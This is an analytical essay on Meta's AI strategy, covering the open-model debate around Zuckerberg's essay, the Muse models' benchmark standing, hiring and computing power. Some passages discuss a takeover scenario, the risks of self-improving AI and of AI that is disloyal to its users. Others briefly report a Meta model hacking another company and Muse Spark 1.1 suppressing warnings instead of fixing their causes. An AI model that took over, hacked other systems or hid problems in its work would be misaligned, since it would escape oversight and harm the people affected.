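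The other main argument is about power. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made it in his response to *AI 2027*, a scenario with an ending in which one company's AI takes over the world. Buterin objected that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous abilities but barely improves everyone else's defences. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, he argued, the second strongest can fit buildings with sensors and filters to protect the people inside. He also wanted people to have AI that runs on their own machines, is loyal to them and protects them from manipulation. He therefore favoured open models, and wanted capabilities slightly behind the best to spread as widely as possible.

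Mowshowitz found this plausible in some fields but was highly sceptical about biology, and he pointed out that an attacker can choose whichever method nobody has prepared for. He also thought that arming everyone would force people to hand more and more decisions to their AIs to keep up. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, replied that in that ending, called the Race ending, nobody works out how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Mowshowitz added that if the leading company cannot do it, individuals have little reason to expect a loyal AI.

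Much of the disagreement depends on whether developers can make AI reliably loyal. If they can, spreading it widely gives people some protection against whoever has the most, but if they can't, every copy is another system that nobody controls. Mowshowitz's point that a company can never take back a published model favours waiting, since the company can still publish later. His argument is less decisive than it looks, though, because a company or government that gains enough power while everyone else waits may be just as hard to dislodge.

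### Muse Spark and the return to open models

Meta's new laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, and kept it closed. According to Quartz (2026), Meta withheld the architecture and code and was considering giving selected partners access through an API, which lets other companies' software use the model. *Life After Llama* describes this as a pivot away from open weights. However, Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg promised the Muse family would include new open models. In July, Meta gave developers API access to the next version, Muse Spark 1.1.

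The first open model, Muse Glimmer, came out on 10 August 2026, sixteen months after Llama 4. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, describes it as designed to run on a laptop. It has 30 billion parameters and a standard Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell it with few conditions. Willison (2026) thought this licence clearly better than the "janky" ones Meta had written for Llama. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta also promised to publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2, its more powerful model, "in coming weeks".

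The 2025 memo therefore signaled a real but temporary and partial retreat. Siegler wrote that Meta would claim never to have left open release, "but they really did", and noted that Glimmer was well short of Meta's best model. The lasting change is that Meta no longer routinely publishes its main models. It kept Muse Spark closed for months before promising to open any version of it, and the open model it released first was small. This is consistent with Zuckerberg's 2025 statement that Meta would choose carefully which models to open.

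Zuckerberg's reasons changed much more than the policy did. In 2025 he gave safety as the reason for caution. In August 2026 he published Meta's 6,500-word essay *The Future is for Everyone* alongside Glimmer. In it he writes that Meta would "resume" open releases now that the new laboratory was "up and running", which makes the gap sound like an organisational delay. He also argues that the most dangerous course is for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

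Meta also had commercial reasons to return to open models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep their best models closed, as Nolan notes, so an American company with good open models had less competition at home. Zuckerberg also asks the government to relax restrictions on training data and to protect distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had been lobbying for help against large-scale distillation. Platformer called the essay "facile" and "self-serving". But Fight for the Future (2026), a campaign group that has worked to destroy Meta's business model, agreed with Zuckerberg that open AI helps prevent a few people from controlling everything. Support from an opponent of Meta suggests that the argument is more than a commercial excuse.

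### The August 2026 essay and Mowshowitz's objections

Most of the essay is a longer version of Buterin's case. Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when they were in the wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. Similarly, he says, one person with superintelligent hacking skills could break into almost anything, but if everyone had them, people would find and repair the weaknesses in their systems. The timing of this argument was awkward, because Fortune (2026) and other outlets were reporting that week that a Meta model had hacked another company.

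This time Zuckerberg also answers the objection that people will use personal superintelligence to automate everyone else's job. He argues that computing power will always be limited, so people will use it to invent valuable new things rather than automate existing jobs. This argument works only while the computing needed to do a job costs more than the person who does it. Elsewhere in the essay, he suggests that a self-improving AI might get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. If that happened, automating an ordinary job could become so cheap that the limit on computing power would hardly matter.

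The same possibility threatens the balance of power that Zuckerberg relies on for safety. He acknowledges that a self-improving AI with a fraction of the world's computing power could become stronger than everyone else combined. He proposes that laboratories put enough computing power into self-improvement to stay competitive, while people direct the "significant majority" of it. But if efficiency can rise a hundredfold, having most of the hardware does not guarantee having most of the intelligence. Zuckerberg is at least discussing superintelligence as Mowshowitz uses the word, and this essay is weaker evidence than the memo that he cannot think about it.

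Zuckerberg is least convincing on whether the AIs will be loyal. He argues that billions of people will adopt personal agents only if they trust them, so widespread adoption would mean that developers had aligned AI with its users. But people can trust a system that later turns out to be unreliable, particularly if it is cleverer than they are. Kokotajlo's objection to Buterin applies equally here.

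Mowshowitz was less sure about this choice than Zuckerberg was. In the spring of 2025 he had seen no good plan for avoiding both a world of competing superintelligences and one in which a few people control them. He was still weighing the two in *Pick Your Poison*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution from before the essay appeared. He also discussed the need to pace the development of the most advanced AI in that interview.

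Zuckerberg addressed who should decide on releases, a question he had left open in 2025. Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. This is a stronger check than any in the memo, though Zuckerberg acknowledges that he still controls Meta.

The board might catch a dangerous model before release, but it could do little about one whose dangers became clear afterwards. On biological and chemical weapons, Zuckerberg writes that there are few precedents to show how likely an attack is, and that "we should adjust our strategy" if harmful examples emerge. A company with a closed model can do that by restricting access or withdrawing the model. If the model is open, Meta can change what it releases next, but people will keep the copies they have downloaded.

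## What the new laboratory produced, August 2025 to December 2026

In mid-August 2025, about six weeks after Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta froze hiring in its AI division. It had hired more than 50 AI researchers and engineers over the previous months, according to a press report that Low (2025) reposted. The freeze coincided with a restructuring of the division and also stopped employees from moving between teams. Wang had to approve any exception for an outside hire, and Meta did not tell staff how long the freeze would last.

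Meta called the hiring freeze "basic organizational planning" in a statement to Reuters, quoted in Slashdot's *Meta Freezes AI Hiring*. The change was abrupt, since Meta had recently offered the researcher Matt Deitke $250 million over four years. But *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* argues that a listed company that has spent billions on new staff is bound to pause and get organised. The freeze did not have to mean a change of strategy. Goldman (2025), in *Meta wants to speed its race to 'superintelligence'*, also described Meta as "doubling down" that week, though investors would still want their billions in advertising revenue. Meta was hiring senior researchers again by October, which supports this reading.

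The first departures were a worse sign. On 28 August, in *AI #131 Part 1*, Mowshowitz wrote, without comment, that three of Meta's recent AI hires had already resigned. If all three were among the 50 or more recruits, Meta had lost up to 6% of them in two months, a much faster rate than Anthropic's 20% or so in two years. Three people are too few to show a trend, though. Their leaving fits Mowshowitz's complaint that Meta was an unpleasant place to work better than his complaint that it attracted people who cared mainly about money, because such people would have stayed until their shares vested.

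By this time he had become less critical of the pay itself. In *AI #129* (2025), two weeks earlier, he accepted Andrew Ng's comparison of Meta with Netflix but thought it also mattered how much more a superior researcher produces than their replacement would. He wrote that to pay a star $100 million a year, a company has to benefit from it and also "tell a social status story" that keeps everyone else from revolting. He thought both conditions now held in AI. The second is probably harder to meet inside one company than across an industry, since Meta's longer-serving researchers could compare their pay with that of the new arrivals.

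Mowshowitz's 28 August post also covers Meta's deal to license technology from the image-generation company Midjourney. He joked that the "AI slop" at Meta would now have better taste, and said he didn't love the idea of making Meta more capable. He wrote that Apple should either stop making its own models or invest enough to compete with the best, because "something in the middle" would not work. Of those two options, Meta had chosen to compete, although in the spring he had recommended that it stop making its own models.

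### Mowshowitz's ranking in late 2025

Mowshowitz gave a fuller judgement in The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*, an interview from later in 2025. He ranked OpenAI first, Anthropic second and Google third, and called xAI a wildcard. He said Meta was "trying to come back", but he thought its sceptics "were proven correct that they didn't have it", though Meta could still go and get it. He said it would be surprising if anyone disrupted the top three in the near term.

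This was a premature verdict on the hiring. The new laboratory was only a few months old and had not released a model, so the sceptics had been proved right only about the Meta that made Llama 4. Mowshowitz also approved of Meta's reported interest in licensing Gemini or ChatGPT. He said Meta could keep developing its own AI without having to use it "while it's terrible".

### Muse Spark

The laboratory released Muse Spark, a closed model, in April 2026, nine months after its founding. It was not among the best models. In *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) compared it with two Chinese open models of about the same date, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, and found it behind both on most benchmarks. By contrast, two of Meta's Llama 3 models had been the best open models in the world when they appeared.

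Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis nevertheless thought that the laboratory's rate of improvement mattered more than where it started, since rebuilding a whole team causes delays. They tried the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, shortly before its release in July. They rated it roughly equal to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the Chinese model GLM 5.2 for general agentic work, in which a model carries out tasks with software tools. Anthropic already had better models by then. Some of the firm's engineers noticed that Muse Spark 1.1 ignored warnings instead of fixing their causes and misused its file-editing tool. SemiAnalysis did not plan to move any of its work to the model.

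Even on an optimistic view, they did not expect Meta to match OpenAI or Anthropic until the end of 2026. They described the frontier as increasingly a race between those two, with Google fading, which is close to Mowshowitz's ranking the year before. But they gave Meta the best chance of catching up, because it alone seemed on course to combine excellent data, people and computing power.

### The Muse agent and Muse Wonder

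The laboratory's first popular product was the Muse app, which Meta launched in the United States on 8 September 2026 with an AI agent that carries out personal tasks. The app quickly became the most popular free app in Apple's App Store and passed 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks, as Witman (2026) reports in *A 44-minute call and a memo*. In *Muse Wonder* (2026), an episode of the podcast Cheeky Pint, Zuckerberg said that Muse coaches him in mixed martial arts by taking still images from cameras in his gym and commenting on his balance and hip position during the one-minute break between rounds. Wang's agent finds and buys obscure teas from farms in Taiwan and Japan.

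These uses are closer to the pleasant consumer products Mowshowitz expected from Zuckerberg in 2025 than to superintelligence. Downloads are also a poor measure of the underlying model, since Meta can advertise an app to much of the world's population. Zuckerberg said he had first set up the coaching with another agent program, OpenClaw, before Muse was working.

Muse Wonder followed on 12 October, with a stronger version called Muse Wonder Full that Meta did not offer to outside developers at launch. According to Witman, it was the first model from the laboratory that Meta called frontier-class. Independent tests the next month put it well behind the leader. The testing company Artificial Analysis, whose Intelligence Index combines results from several tests into one number, gave Muse Wonder a score of 44 in *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36...* (2026) and Anthropic's newest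 model 65 in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* (2026).

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Meta. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 four weeks after Muse Wonder, and Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.2 at its highest setting. The score of 44 is also for the ordinary Muse Wonder, not Muse Wonder Full. But the Full version would have to score 21 points higher to match Fable 5.2, and the ordinary version is only eight points ahead of Meta's Muse Ember, which costs about a fiftieth as much per task. The optimistic case, in which Meta catches up by the end of 2026, now looks unlikely.

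### Zuckerberg's and Wang's account

On the same podcast, released the day Muse Wonder launched, Zuckerberg and Wang explained how they had rebuilt the team. As Witman tells it, Zuckerberg began asking people for advice in April 2025, after the poor reception of Llama 4, and messaged Wang to ask if he had time for a call. They talked for about 44 minutes. Two days later Wang sent him a long memo about what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. His first principle was "talent density", meaning that a few excellent people matter more than a large staff. His second was to be willing to start from scratch. Zuckerberg agreed, and wanted somebody who could persuade the best researchers to leave their laboratories.

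This account makes the huge offers look more deliberate than they did at the time. If a handful of people will decide the result, it makes sense to spend most of the recruiting budget on them. The account also helps explain why Zuckerberg chose a chief who was not a researcher, since he wanted a recruiter.

The researchers' pay soon became a small part of Meta's investment in AI. At the end of 2025 Zuckerberg was preparing to commit what he loosely called "$100 billion, $200 billion", mostly for data centres and chips, and he had not yet seen the new models. He recalled asking Wang whether he was sure it would work. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, took Wang aside several times at an executive gathering in Hawaii to tell him that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Meta now expects capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, up from $72.2 billion in 2025. Ten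 pay packages of $300 million would equal about 2% of the 2026 figure, compared with about 4% of the 2025 figure.

The story is probably a little too neat, since executives who have just launched a product like to describe the risks they took to make it. But it is not entirely flattering, because six months after the recruiting campaign, Zuckerberg still had no finished model to judge the results by. He committed the money based on signs of progress and his trust in Wang.

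### Who left and who joined

Meta has continued to attract senior researchers. Besides Andrew Tulloch, it hired three other members of the founding team at his startup, Thinking Machines Lab: Joshua Gross, Mark Jen and Yinghai Lu. It also hired Jason Wei, Hyung Won Chung and Zhiqing Sun from OpenAI. MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta hired Luke Metz, another co-founder of Thinking Machines and a former OpenAI researcher. The hiring of so many people from one startup suggests that famous recruits do attract their colleagues.

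Others have left, including the three who resigned in the first summer and the prized recruits who had gone by August 2026. In April 2026 Meta hired three members of OpenAI's computing team, and one had quit by July because of what Kan and colleagues call "culture issues" in Meta's infrastructure organisation. These reports are not enough to calculate a retention rate for the 2025 recruits. The rate matters because Kan and colleagues think that letting the top researchers leave could all but doom the laboratory.

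### Why the models are an imperfect test of the hiring

Meta changed several other things while it was hiring, including its data, and any of these changes could have made its models better or worse. It began recording its employees' screens, keystrokes and mouse movements, which can help engineers build realistic training tasks from ordinary office work. After complaints, it strengthened the privacy protections and let staff pause the recording for 30 minutes. In late May 2026 it assigned about 3,000 engineers to work full-time on making such tasks.

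A model learns from these tasks by reinforcement learning. It attempts a whole job, such as fixing a bug in a program, and receives a reward if a checker finds the result correct. Kan and colleagues consider this kind of data an underrated advantage for Meta. They compare Meta's effort with that of Mercor, a large supplier of such data, whose experts logged about 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026, equivalent to some 4,800 people working full-time.

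In the 2025 interview, Nathan Labenz suggested that xAI might win by training on engineering problems from Elon Musk's other companies. Mowshowitz replied that if that kind of data turned out to be decisive, competitors could acquire it too. Anthropic was already doing so, and Kan and colleagues call it by far the most aggressive buyer of coding data among the laboratories. Meta's data may therefore help the company catch up without giving it a lasting lead.

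Computing power is harder to copy quickly. SemiAnalysis projects that Meta will have more of it for AI than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of 2026. Much of it will go to recommendations and advertising, but even on conservative assumptions the share left for training is comparable to what those two companies have. If Meta's next models are much better, the chips will be part of the reason. They cannot have helped Muse Wonder much if they arrived only in the last months of the year.

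However, plenty of chips do not guarantee a leading model. Musk's AI business has so many that it sells $26 billion worth of computing a year to Anthropic and Google. A laboratory's researchers and the quality of its management must account for part of the difference, but Meta replaced its researchers and their leaders at the same time, so an outsider can't easily tell whether a weak model came from poor recruits, poor management of good recruits, or a new team that had not had enough time.

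The results so far agree with Mowshowitz's low expectations of June 2025, since two generations of Muse models have trailed the leaders. They are weaker evidence for his explanation that very high pay would attract the wrong people and give them the wrong incentives. A team of excellent researchers starting from scratch would also have been slow at first. If starting from scratch was the main problem, Meta should gain on its rivals as the team settles down, whereas badly chosen or poorly motivated people would probably keep it behind. Meta and Anthropic both improved between April and October 2026, and it is not clear that the gap between them narrowed.
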